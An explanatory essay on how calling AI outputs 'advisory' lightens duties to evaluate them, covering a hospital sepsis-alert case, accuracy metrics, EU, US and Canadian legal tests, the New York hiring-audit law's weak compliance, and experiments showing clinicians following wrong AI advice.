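# Calling AI outputs advisory, and the duty to evaluate them

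## What does it mean to call an AI system's output advisory?

Many AI systems produce advice, such as a warning that a patient may have an infection, a score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend, or a suggested block of code. A person then decides what to do with it. Developers (who build the systems) and deployers (the hospitals, courts, agencies and companies that use them) often call this "decision support", and some laws make a similar distinction. An advisory label is any statement by a developer, a deployer or a law that a system only informs a decision that a person makes. The label affects evaluation duties, which are obligations to measure how well a system works, before or during use, and to record or report the result. These duties are often lighter, or missing, where a person makes the final decision.

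A hospital alert that a nurse may ignore is one example of an advisory output. Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when the hospital's software flagged a new patient for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the charge nurse told Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart refused because he had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, so the fluid could end up in her lungs. A doctor who overheard the argument ordered dopamine instead, which raises blood pressure without adding volume. Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025) reports instead that the patient got a slow infusion of fluids. The hospital would not discuss the case, but described AI as a tool that "supports, not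 supersedes" its staff's judgment.

So the alert was formally advice, but at the bedside it came with a protocol and an instruction from a superior. Euronews reports that the largest US nurses' union is campaigning for nurses to be protected from discipline when they disregard automated advice. The alert may still well have been right about sepsis, since Hart objected to the fluids and not to the diagnosis. Neither account includes a figure for how often the hospital's alerts were right.

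### Three senses of "advisory"

Calling an AI system's output advisory can be a factual claim about who takes the last step. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, March 2026) offers a causal test, which is whether the process would still produce a result without the person. If it would not, the person is a necessary part of the decision. If it would produce a result by default and the person can only stop or change it, the person is a corrector. A required approval makes the person a necessary part, while a short window for a veto makes the person a corrector, even though a well-known scale of automation puts the two just one step apart. A judge who sees a recidivism score is a necessary part, since no sentence follows without the judge. A clinician who supervises an early-warning system in intensive care is a corrector, because the alerts go out unless the clinician intervenes.

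The answer depends on where one sets the boundaries of the process, as Baum and Laux acknowledge. Hart had no part in producing the alert, but the patient would get no fluid until a nurse hung the bag. By contrast, *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (Cheng, 2026) describes a system whose alert calls the hospital's rapid response team without anyone having to agree first, though clinicians may still choose the treatment.

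Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone with the preparation and the position to monitor the system and to intervene in ways that substantially reduce its risks. A person who clicks "approve" on every case is not overseeing the system, even if every decision requires that approval.

"Advisory" can also be a legal category. Some rules attach duties only to decisions that a machine makes alone, and giving a person the title of decision-maker does not necessarily make the machine's output advisory. In *SCHUFA*, a case about credit scores, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the score was the decision because the lender simply adopted it.

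The label can also be a disclaimer in a contract, in a manual or on a screen. Northpointe, which developed the COMPAS recidivism score, wrote that staff should "use their professional judgment and override the computed risk as appropriate" (quoted in Green, 2022, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*). Such a line is easy to write, and by itself it doesn't establish that the output is advisory in fact or in law. Under older guidance from the UK medicines regulator, reported by Out-Law News, software was unlikely to count as a medical device if the professional made the decisions based on the advice displayed. But a general disclaimer ("this product is not a medical device") was unacceptable if the maker's other material made medical claims.

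### The evaluation duties and the basic measures

The duties that the label can lighten are these:

- Testing before release: the developer measures the system on cases it did not learn from.
- Local validation: the deployer tests the system on its own cases before relying on it there.
- Accuracy tracking: someone compares the outputs with what turned out to be true, continuously, while the system is in use.
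- Outcome audits: someone checks whether the people affected fare better or worse with the system in place.
- Incident reporting: staff report errors and near misses to a body that can act on them.

In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a health-industry group, issued guidance for US hospitals that covers much of this. Hospitals should ask vendors whether they can validate a tool locally and should name who monitors it afterwards, according to Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI*. Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* adds outcome checks and a process for reporting errors. But this is only guidance, and sharing safety events across the industry is voluntary. Hart's case did reach the public AI Incident Database,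 as incident 1374, with a single report dated February 2026, some years after the event.

Advisory outputs can be evaluated, and some deployers evaluate them even though the "advisory" label removes the obligation to do so. UC Davis Health ran a chest sensor called BioButton alongside its existing monitors for about a year, and dropped it because the alerts offered no clear advantage. ARC Northwest London's *Digital Sepsis Alert* reports an outcome audit in which patients flagged by the alert had a 14% relative reduction in hospital deaths and were 35% more likely to get intravenous antibiotics within an hour.

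The basic measures of accuracy all come from comparing outputs with the truth. Suppose a sepsis alert runs on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis (the numbers are invented).

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 190 | 230 |
| No alert | 10 | 760 | 770 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of patients without it whom the system does not flag (760 of 950, also 80%). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are right (40 of 230, or about 17%). A nurse looking at an alert needs this last number. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that sensitivity and specificity start from the outcome, which nobody knows when the prediction is made. Plain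 accuracy can mislead here, because the system is right about 800 patients in 1,000, while one that never flagged anyone would be right about 950.

At a hospital where 10 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the same software would produce 8 correct alerts and 198 false ones if its sensitivity and specificity stayed at 80%. Its positive predictive value would fall to about 4%. This is the main reason that a developer's test, however good, can't replace local validation.

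The table also depends on where someone sets the threshold for an alert. Two other measures assess the scores themselves. AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches observed risk. If a well-calibrated system gives a group of patients a 20% risk, about 20% of them should turn out to have the condition. A system can do well on one measure and badly on the other, since dividing every probability by 100 doesn't change the AUC. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant. On 894 women its AUC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than it had predicted. The model ranked the patients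 well but gave risks that were too low, which matters to a surgeon who relies on the percentage itself.

### The argument that the label relies on

People seldom spell out why a human decision-maker should make measurement less necessary. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other policy texts on human oversight of government algorithms and found the same untested assumption underneath them, that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Put as steps, the argument goes like this:

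1. A person makes the final decision.
2. A person who makes the final decision will catch the system's errors.
3. So the system's errors do not reach anyone affected.
4. So nobody needs to measure the system.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a risk score to help screen reports of child neglect and abuse. Its human services department came close to asserting the first three steps when it said it expected "few, if any, unintended adverse effects", given its workers' willingness to use their own discretion.

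Premises 1 and 2 are empirical. Premise 1 is a claim about a workplace, though it looks like a definition. It can be true in only a thin sense, since people who use AI in different ways could all sign a form saying that a person decides. In interviews for *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a clinician described making "the final call" with the AI in the background, while a worker in another decision-support job said that the AI recommendation "becomes the starting point".

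The argument depends mostly on premise 2. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026), a framework for safety-critical work, rightly cautions that "Human authority does not imply human correctness". Most of the experiments that Green reviews are evidence against the premise, with some exceptions (Allegheny's own screeners overrode many of their tool's errors). The premise is also much harder to satisfy for some errors than for others. In the invented table, a nurse can examine the 190 patients with false alerts and set the alerts aside. For the 10 patients the system missed, the nurse has no advice to reject and must find them unaided among 770.

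Even if people caught every error, step 3 would follow only if catching errors took no time away from other work. Elven Mitchell, an intensive-care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, and that hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate each one, which pulls nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser says it tests its tools rigorously and monitors them continuously. If Mitchell's estimate is right, the positive predictive value is about 50%, far better than in the table, but other patients still get less care while nurses deal with the false alerts.

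Step 4 also needs the normative premise that errors are worth measuring only if the person fails to catch them. Even if we accept that, somebody has to compare the advice, the decision and the outcome to know that premise 2 holds in a given hospital or court. That comparison makes up most of the evaluation that is supposed to be unnecessary under step 4.

### How the label reduces evaluation

Calling a system's output advisory can put the system outside a law's scope. The EU's data protection rules on automated decisions, for instance, cover decisions that rest "solely" on automated processing. In *Humanwashing* (May 2026), Wilson, Swana and colleagues suspect that the public will know "not much" about all the systems that do involve a person.

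Calling an output advisory can also move responsibility to the user. After a false facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the companies behind the system blamed the people operating it, and the police chief blamed the investigation. According to Green, the same chief had put the system's error rate at 96%. The department disciplined the detective. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a similar problem in hospitals that expect nurses to use untested tools during their shifts but give no guidance on who is responsible for the tools' errors. If the user is always at fault for following bad advice, the developer has less reason to find out how often the advice is bad.

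In the last route, which is probably common, nobody records whether the advice turned out to be right. A patient's chart may show what the doctor ordered but not whether the alert was correct. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) proposes that agencies monitor how often officials override a system's recommendation, and treats an official who never overrides as evidence that no meaningful oversight exists. That would be an easy first step. But an override may fix an error or introduce one, and agencies can't tell which without knowing the outcome.

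Wilson and colleagues call some of this "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. They mean talk of a "human in the loop" that is intended to present a system in the best light without disclosing its possible downsides. They trace the loop back to remotely operated machines, which sent information to a human operator and received instructions in return. They argue that deployed decision systems have no such return path, so the phrase reassures people but describes very little. The paper is an argument and presents no new data on how common the practice is. Its definition also depends on the speaker's purpose, which an outsider can rarely prove. The paper ends with a test that is easier to use, which is to ask what effect the human has on the decisions and whether anyone has evidence of that effect.

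A missing answer to that test does not prove bad faith. Deliberate avoidance means adding a reviewer, or the word "support", to escape a duty, and Green warns that rules about "solely" automated decisions reward this. But honestly classifying a system that really does leave the decision to a person can also leave a gap in evaluation. *Transparent Information Flow Modeling for Role-Aware AI Act Assessment* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) examines a recruitment tool that a municipality was considering. The vendor had classed the tool as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, which brings the heavier duties, and also stated that it only supports recruiters. Both statements were fair, but recruiters would receive a ranked list whose scores they could not edit, and with many applicants the easiest course is to accept the ranking. The vendor had tested its most-used scoring models for bias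 by gender and ethnicity and detected none, but it had not fully tested or planned for automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without enough checking.

Taking precautions that the law may not require is one sign of a developer's good faith. *AllotNet* (2026) describes a tool that ranks households for humanitarian aid and queues them for human review. Its designers do not allow it to reject anyone. They use the AI Act's high-risk category as their legal reference point, although that category covers benefit systems used by or for public authorities, and an aid agency may not be one. They also do not treat human oversight as a guarantee. So far they have validated the model only on a synthetic population. A household near the bottom of a long queue could also still wait a long time for a reviewer.

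## Which laws apply less strictly when a person makes the final decision?

Few laws use the word "advisory". Instead, laws attach duties to systems that make a decision or influence it enough, and a word such as "solely", "materially" or "principal" sets how much influence is enough. If a system has less influence than that, the law's duty to evaluate it usually doesn't apply.

A hypothetical hiring tool makes the wordings easier to compare. An employer receives 400 applications for one job. A vendor's software scores each résumé against the job description and ranks the applicants. A recruiter reads the top 40 résumés, interviews ten people and hires one. The recruiter is allowed to open any of the other 360 résumés but doesn't have time. The vendor promises in its brochure that the software only supports recruiters and that people make all hiring decisions.

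The brochure is right about the person who got the job. It is much less clear who rejected the 360.

### European law: "solely" and "materially"

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. If an exception such as consent allows the decision, the person can usually demand human intervention and contest the result. The employer first judges whether its own process is solely automated, and a regulator or court may later disagree.

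If "solely" meant that nobody had touched the case, one signature would be enough to avoid the rule. The EU's Court of Justice partly closed this loophole in December 2023 with its credit-score ruling, *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21). A person who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA, a German credit agency, how it had calculated their score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that its clients made the decisions. The Court ruled that a score can itself be the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, the applicant couldn't get an explanation from anyone, since the lender didn't know how the score worked and the agency wouldn't have to explain it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led to a refusal almost every time.

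After *SCHUFA*, whether Article 22 applies depends more on how heavily the person signing the decision relies on the output than on who signs it. In the hiring example, it probably applies to the 360 applicants whose rank was the only thing that counted, but probably not to the 40 whose résumés the recruiter read. Reliance is a matter of how recruiters behave, so if an employer keeps no record of how often they depart from the ranking, neither the employer nor a rejected applicant can show whether Article 22 applies.

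Article 22 of the GDPR is mostly about rights to human review and doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure accuracy. A recital (part of the law's non-binding preamble) calls for appropriate statistical procedures and for keeping the risk of errors low. The closest the GDPR comes to a duty to evaluate is the impact assessment in Article 35, which covers extensive automated evaluation of people "on which decisions are based". Unlike Article 22, this wording doesn't include "solely", so calling an output advisory shouldn't remove the duty to do the assessment. The Commission proposed rewording Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments from November 2025, but kept the word "solely".

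The EU's AI Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, and gives developers of listed systems heavier duties, such as risk management, documentation, accuracy requirements and monitoring after sale. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", and does one of four kinds of work: a narrow procedural task, improving something a person has already finished, detecting patterns in past decisions, or a preparatory task. The exemption never covers systems that profile people, such as those that score applicants on their résumés.

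The brochure therefore doesn't help the vendor. The European Commission's *Employment* page, which gives examples of how to classify hiring systems, includes a tool very like the invented one. Recruiters in that example "retain discretion to review, override, or supplement" the recommendations, but the tool is still high-risk because its scores are a primary input to the decision. In another example, a background-check tool's risk flags can push an applicant down the pile before anyone opens the file. The Commission gives little weight to human review in that case, even though it is "formally part of the process".

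The European Commission does exempt some listed systems, including one that checks professional credentials against an official registry, one that proposes interview times, and one that extracts information from CVs into a database for recruiters to search. The last exemption seems generous, because if the software misreads a CV and leaves out a qualification, the applicant won't appear when a recruiter searches for that qualification.

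The developer applies this test to its own product. Under Article 6(4), a developer that considers its listed system exempt documents its reasons and gives them to the authorities on request. Wachter (2024), in *Limitations and Loopholes in the EU AI Act and AI Liability Directives*, objects that the developer can start selling right after this assessment without anyone's approval, and that the authorities may lack the time and resources to check it. In the Commission's first draft, every system built for a listed use was high-risk by default. Timing is also a problem, because the developer makes the assessment before anybody uses the system, while the output's influence on decisions depends largely on the deployer.

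Deployers have far fewer duties in any case. They must keep records, monitor the system and arrange human oversight, but Wachter points out that most private companies need not assess a system's impact on fundamental rights. The private employer in the example would be exempt from this assessment, which a town hall using the same ranking tool would have to do.

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply to hiring tools in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus proposed postponing them until December 2027 at the latest and ending the public registration of systems that developers had themselves declared exempt. It left the "materially influencing" test unchanged.

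### North American tests

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers automated tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" in hiring or promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, defined that phrase in a 2023 rule more narrowly than its ordinary meaning, which would cover many advisory tools. Under the rule, a tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

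The rule covers the invented tool as described, because the score alone kept the 360 from going forward. It gives the example of a résumé screener used only "to screen at an early point in the application process". But suppose the employer instead gives the score a weight of 35%, years of experience 35% and a writing sample 30%. The score no longer outweighs every other criterion, so the employer, which compares the weights itself, can say that the rule doesn't apply, although the software is the same. If the score's weight rises to 36% and experience's falls to 34%, the rule applies again.

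When the law applies, it requires a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor, with a public summary. The auditor calculates the percentage of each group that the tool selects, then divides it by the highest percentage for any group. In the rule's example, the tool selects 52% of white applicants and 44% of Black applicants, which gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84. This ratio is useful, but it doesn't measure accuracy. A tool that picked applicants at random would score close to 1, and nothing in the audit would show that its advice was worthless. The law also sets no minimum ratio.

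The city had earlier used broader wording for its own agencies. According to *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019), a law on agency systems covered any that agencies used to "make or assist in making decisions", though it set up only a task force to survey them. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the city still relies on its agencies to declare which AI tools they use.

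Colorado's AI Act, as signed in 2024, is a better example of a broad test backed by a duty to evaluate. It covers any system that makes an important decision, such as hiring, or is a "substantial factor" in one, meaning that it assists in making the decision and is capable of altering the outcome. That clearly includes the ranking tool, however carefully the recruiter reads. Developers and deployers make the first judgment about whether a system is covered, and the state's attorney general can enforce the act against them. Deployers must complete a yearly impact assessment that includes the metrics they use to evaluate the system's performance. But the legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026 and then moved to replace the act with a narrower law, so the 2024 text is useful as an example of a broad test but is not a reliable guide to Colorado employers' current duties.

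California has two tests, which lead to different results. The state's privacy agency regulates technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. Under the agency's 2025 rules, human involvement requires a person who knows how to interpret the output, reviews it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Someone who approves every recommendation unread doesn't meet that standard. An earlier draft also covered tools that "substantially facilitate" human decisions, but the agency dropped those words. A business that uses a covered tool for hiring must prepare a written risk assessment, and from January 2027 it must also give applicants notice and, with exceptions, a way to opt out.

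California's rules against employment discrimination, in force since October 2025, cover any computational process that makes a decision or "facilitates human decision making". They don't require an employer to test its tool, but whether the employer tested for bias can count as evidence if an applicant sues. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes the result as increasingly complex for employers.

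The White House's Office of Management and Budget set rules for US federal agencies' use of AI in memo M-25-21, issued in April 2025. Under the memo, AI is "high-impact" if its output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. A system can still be high-impact when a person makes the final decision, because its output can be the principal basis for that decision. High-impact systems need testing before use, an impact assessment and continuing monitoring. The agency decides whether a system fits the definition, though some uses are presumed to be high-impact, and the agency's chief AI officer can waive the requirements.

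Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, covers any technology that "assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" in an administrative decision. A department must complete and publish an impact assessment before it uses the system, test for unintended bias, and monitor the outcomes. The assessment places the system at one of four risk levels. At the upper two, a person must make the final decision as an extra safeguard, and the department must still test the system.

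The table sets out what each test means for the ranking tool.

| Law or rule | Deciding words | Who decides first | Duty that depends on them | Does it cover the ranking tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "solely" automated | Employer | Human review and a right to contest | Probably for the 360, probably not for the 40 |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | "materially influencing" | Vendor | Testing, documentation, monitoring | Yes |
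| New York City, Local Law 144 | Output outweighs every other criterion | Employer | Yearly bias audit | Yes, unless the employer changes the weights |
| Colorado, 2024 text | "substantial factor" | Vendor and employer | Yearly impact assessment | Yes |
| California, privacy rules | "substantially replaces" | Employer | Risk assessment | Probably for the 360, probably not for the 40 |
| California, employment rules | "facilitates" | Employer | None, but testing can be evidence | Yes |
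| US memo M-25-21 | "principal basis" | Agency | Testing, impact assessment, monitoring | Probably, if a federal agency is hiring |
| Canada's directive | "assists or replaces" | Department | Impact assessment, bias testing, monitoring | Yes, if a federal department uses it for an administrative decision |

Now suppose the recruiter reads all 400 résumés and treats the score as one hint among several. The AI Act, Colorado's 2024 text, California's employment rules and Canada's directive would still cover the tool, while Article 22, the New York rule and California's privacy rules probably would not. That may be fair if the recruiter catches the tool's errors, but none of those last three requires anyone to check whether the recruiter does.

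### What employers did with the New York test

Local Law 144 provides the best evidence of what happens when deployers apply such a test to themselves, because it has been in force since July 2023 and compliance is supposed to be visible on employers' websites. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) describes how 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in October and November 2023. They searched as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes per employer, and found 18 bias audits and 13 notices telling applicants about a tool. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

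The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. An employer without a posted audit may use no such tool, may never have heard of the law, may still be looking for an auditor, or may have decided that its tool is out of scope, and an outsider can't tell which. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that a researcher can count the employers who comply but not those who don't. The sample also leaned towards professional jobs, since it came largely from employers that hire Cornell University graduates.

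Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said that the New York law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit but argued in a long disclaimer that the law did not cover its tool. Others assured applicants that they did not rely "solely" on automated tools. That word comes from the GDPR, and avoiding sole reliance is not enough to escape the New York law. Another employer reported that it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in the city, which complies with the law.

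Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that employers did publish were below 0.8, the threshold US regulators use as a rule of thumb to spot possible discrimination. But these audits may make the tools on the market look fairer than they are. In interviews for a companion study, auditors said that many tools fall below 0.8, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. An employer that publishes a bad ratio gives evidence to anyone who wants to sue, while the fine for publishing nothing is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

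More audits appeared later. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 that were public by early November 2024. The compliance rate is still unknown because nobody knows how many employers should have posted one.

The city did little to find out. The New York State Comptroller examined DCWP's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). DCWP had found one problem in 32 companies' audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's 311 hotline, and 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. 100 Percent Bronx (2025), a local blog that reposted the comptroller's newsletter, adds that the department had particular trouble when employers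 didn't disclose their use of AI. That is to be expected when a law relies on employers to decide first whether it applies to them.

DCWP agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations, including interviews with employers and demonstrations of their tools. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, tells businesses to expect the department's enforcement in general to be "more aggressive and sophisticated". New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees.

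The employer that would pay for an audit decides whether the test requires one. Few employers explained their decisions, and nearly all of those that did had concluded that they didn't need an audit. Some of them were surely right, and none of this proves that any employer rearranged its hiring process to escape an audit.

### The token human

The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to sue over harm from AI. But it covered only harm from fully automated systems, and Wachter objects that a company could have avoided liability by including a token "human in the loop". The objection is strong because the person would not have needed to do anything useful. The Commission announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. The objection does not apply directly to the AI Act, where Wachter's complaint is about developers who classify their own systems.

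Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) extend the idea to the AI Act in *Red Teaming AI Policy*. They study "avoision", conduct between lawful avoidance and unlawful evasion that follows the letter of a law but defeats its purpose. A tactic counts as avoision only if it also makes economic sense. This one could, since estimates of the cost of making a system comply with the Act go as high as €400,000.

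The tactics differ in what a company is trying to escape. It may try to get outside the Act's scope, for instance by arguing that its product is not an "AI system". It may stay in scope but claim an exemption, such as the ones for scientific research and open-source software. Or it may accept that the Act applies and aim for a category with lighter duties. A developer might describe a product for schools as a general-purpose model, or define its intended purpose so narrowly that a customer who uses it for anything else takes on the developer's obligations. In an older example, Chrysler designed its 2001 PT Cruiser to count as a light truck, which had to meet less demanding environmental rules than a passenger car.

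Calling an AI system's outputs advisory is mainly a way to try to keep the system outside the AI Act's scope. The Act defines an AI system as "machine-based" and operating with "varying levels of autonomy". Yew and colleagues suggest that a company could add a "human veneer", a person who receives advice and is free to ignore it, and then argue that the system as a whole runs partly on people and has no real autonomy. In a variant of this strategy, the person is outside the EU, so that what reaches Europeans is formally a human decision. Legal scholars have made a similar argument about US medical device law.

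The veneer argument looks like a weak reading of the Act. The Act's definition of an AI system lists "recommendations" among the outputs, which would be odd if advice that people are free to ignore fell outside it. The Commission's hiring examples also treat tools that recruiters can override as high-risk. The version of the argument that relies on a person abroad is harder to dismiss, although a recital states that the Act should cover systems whose output is intended for use in the EU. Yew and colleagues acknowledge that they have little documentation of such behaviour under such a new law and that most of their tactics are hypotheses. They recommend that lawmakers state explicitly that human veneers don't take a system out of scope.

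A company can also try to change the legal test. Yew and colleagues note that Workday, which sells recruiting software, has proposed policies that would cover AI only if it is a "controlling" factor in an important decision. Under that wording, the ranking tool might be exempt because the recruiter reads 40 of the 400 résumés.

### A public agency that used the label and kept the duty

One example is in the public algorithm register of a Dutch municipality, which *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) does not name. The register lists 18 algorithmic systems in use and two retired ones. One entry is for Avola, a decision-support tool that caseworkers use to determine whether people are eligible for welfare benefits. Avola is a rule engine that applies the law's written conditions step by step, and legal experts check the translation from law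 to software. The entry describes the caseworkers' discretion over the final decision.

The municipality nevertheless labels Avola high risk and, according to the entry, has assessed the tool's impact on data protection and fundamental rights. The AI Act may not have required this, because its recitals exclude systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons", which fairly describes software that codifies a statute. New York's definition would also exclude a hiring tool built the same way, because it requires some form of machine learning. Canada's directive would cover a federal equivalent of Avola, since it applies to any technology that assists a decision.

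But an impact assessment need not measure how often a system is wrong. de Troya and colleagues describe the fundamental rights impact assessment as a tool for reflection within the organisation, not a strict instrument for outside auditors. They also held interviews and mapping workshops with eight people from the municipality, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups. The participants identified hazards that nobody could have seen from the register alone, including wrongful denial of benefits, a decline in the tool's performance over time, and people being unable to contest a wrong decision. A caseworker with full discretion might catch a wrongful denial in a particular case, but somebody would have to track the tool's results across many cases to notice a decline in its performance.

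## Do people catch the errors in advice they are free to reject?

There is little reason to pay for advice that never changes a decision. If advice does change decisions, its errors can change them too, and somebody needs to know how often that happens. So a developer can't easily argue both that a system improves decisions and that its errors don't matter because a person makes the final decision.

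The Wisconsin Supreme Court faced this dilemma in 2016, in *State v. Loomis*, when it allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores at sentencing. The court praised risk scores because they could produce better outcomes, but said judges could use them only to inform a sentence, not to determine it. It upheld Loomis's sentence, reasoning that the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. The court may have been right about that, but Green objects that scores can't improve sentencing without changing some sentences.

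The second half of the dilemma doesn't always hold. Advice that never changes a decision could still save time, for instance if it helps a radiologist reach the same conclusion faster. But if people save time by checking less, errors can get through again.

People don't catch every error in advice they are free to reject, so advice can change decisions for the worse as well as for the better. In the experiment in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, people read radiographs before and after they saw an AI's feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). It would not have fallen at all if they had rejected wrong advice whenever their own reading was right. On these averages, the feedback would still help overall unless the AI was wrong in at least about three-quarters of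 cases.

### What people do with wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the physicians got unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

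The physicians given error-free advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic accuracy, and those given flawed advice averaged 73.3%. Those averages are 11.6 points apart, but the reported effect is 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) because it comes from a statistical model that adjusts for other differences in the data. The second group's advice contained errors in only three of the six cases, so if the whole effect arose in those three, accuracy there fell by about 28 points.

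The control group received correct AI advice, so the 14-point difference could combine two effects, because the errors may have misled some physicians and also deprived them of help that the control group had. A physician who ignored ChatGPT and reasoned alone might also have scored below 84.9%. The trial therefore can't show how much worse wrong advice is than none, or that automation bias explains the whole difference. It also doesn't show that the training was useless, since no untrained physicians took part, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis.

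Experience seems to give some protection against wrong advice. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and give each a BI-RADS category, a standard rating that helps doctors decide what to do next. An AI system appeared to suggest a category for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The group sizes below come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

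| Experience | Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These falls are very large, but they don't measure how often radiologists follow wrong advice at work. The AI was simulated, it was wrong far more often than systems in clinical use, and no patient's care depended on the answers. Every reading also came with a suggestion, so we don't know how the same radiologists would have done on those 12 mammograms unaided.

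A smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does have that comparison. Nine readers looked at 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, down from 19 of 30 without AI. For moderately experienced readers the number fell from 18 to 14, and for very experienced readers it stayed at 19. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that experts are immune, but it suggests that Dratsch's figures for experts are not universal.

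Cases that a system fails to flag may be at least as troublesome. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. With the AI, the readers' median sensitivity for the cancers it missed fell from 71% to 39%. The researchers deliberately included many AI errors, so the size of the fall may differ in ordinary screening. But the study suggests that the ten patients the software missed in the invented sepsis example could be harder for a nurse to find than if the hospital had no software.

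People can also doubt advice and follow it anyway. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026), in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, gave 59 nurses and nine physicians 21 fictional cases each. The AI recommendation was wrong in 11 of them. After every case the participants learned whether the recommendation had been right, and they gained or lost points for their decision. They accepted 374 of 748 wrong recommendations (50%) and rejected 112 of 680 correct ones (16%). On average they had rated the wrong recommendations as less trustworthy than the correct ones, so they had some sense of which were bad. This was a pilot study with participants recruited by a survey company, and nobody verified their credentials.

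People may follow wrong advice even when they recognise the right answer. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents read breast images alongside AI risk estimates, some of them wrong. In 19.4% of the cases where residents chose the correct BI-RADS category despite a wrong estimate, they still changed the patient's management to match the estimate, which a hospital that checked only the readings would have missed.

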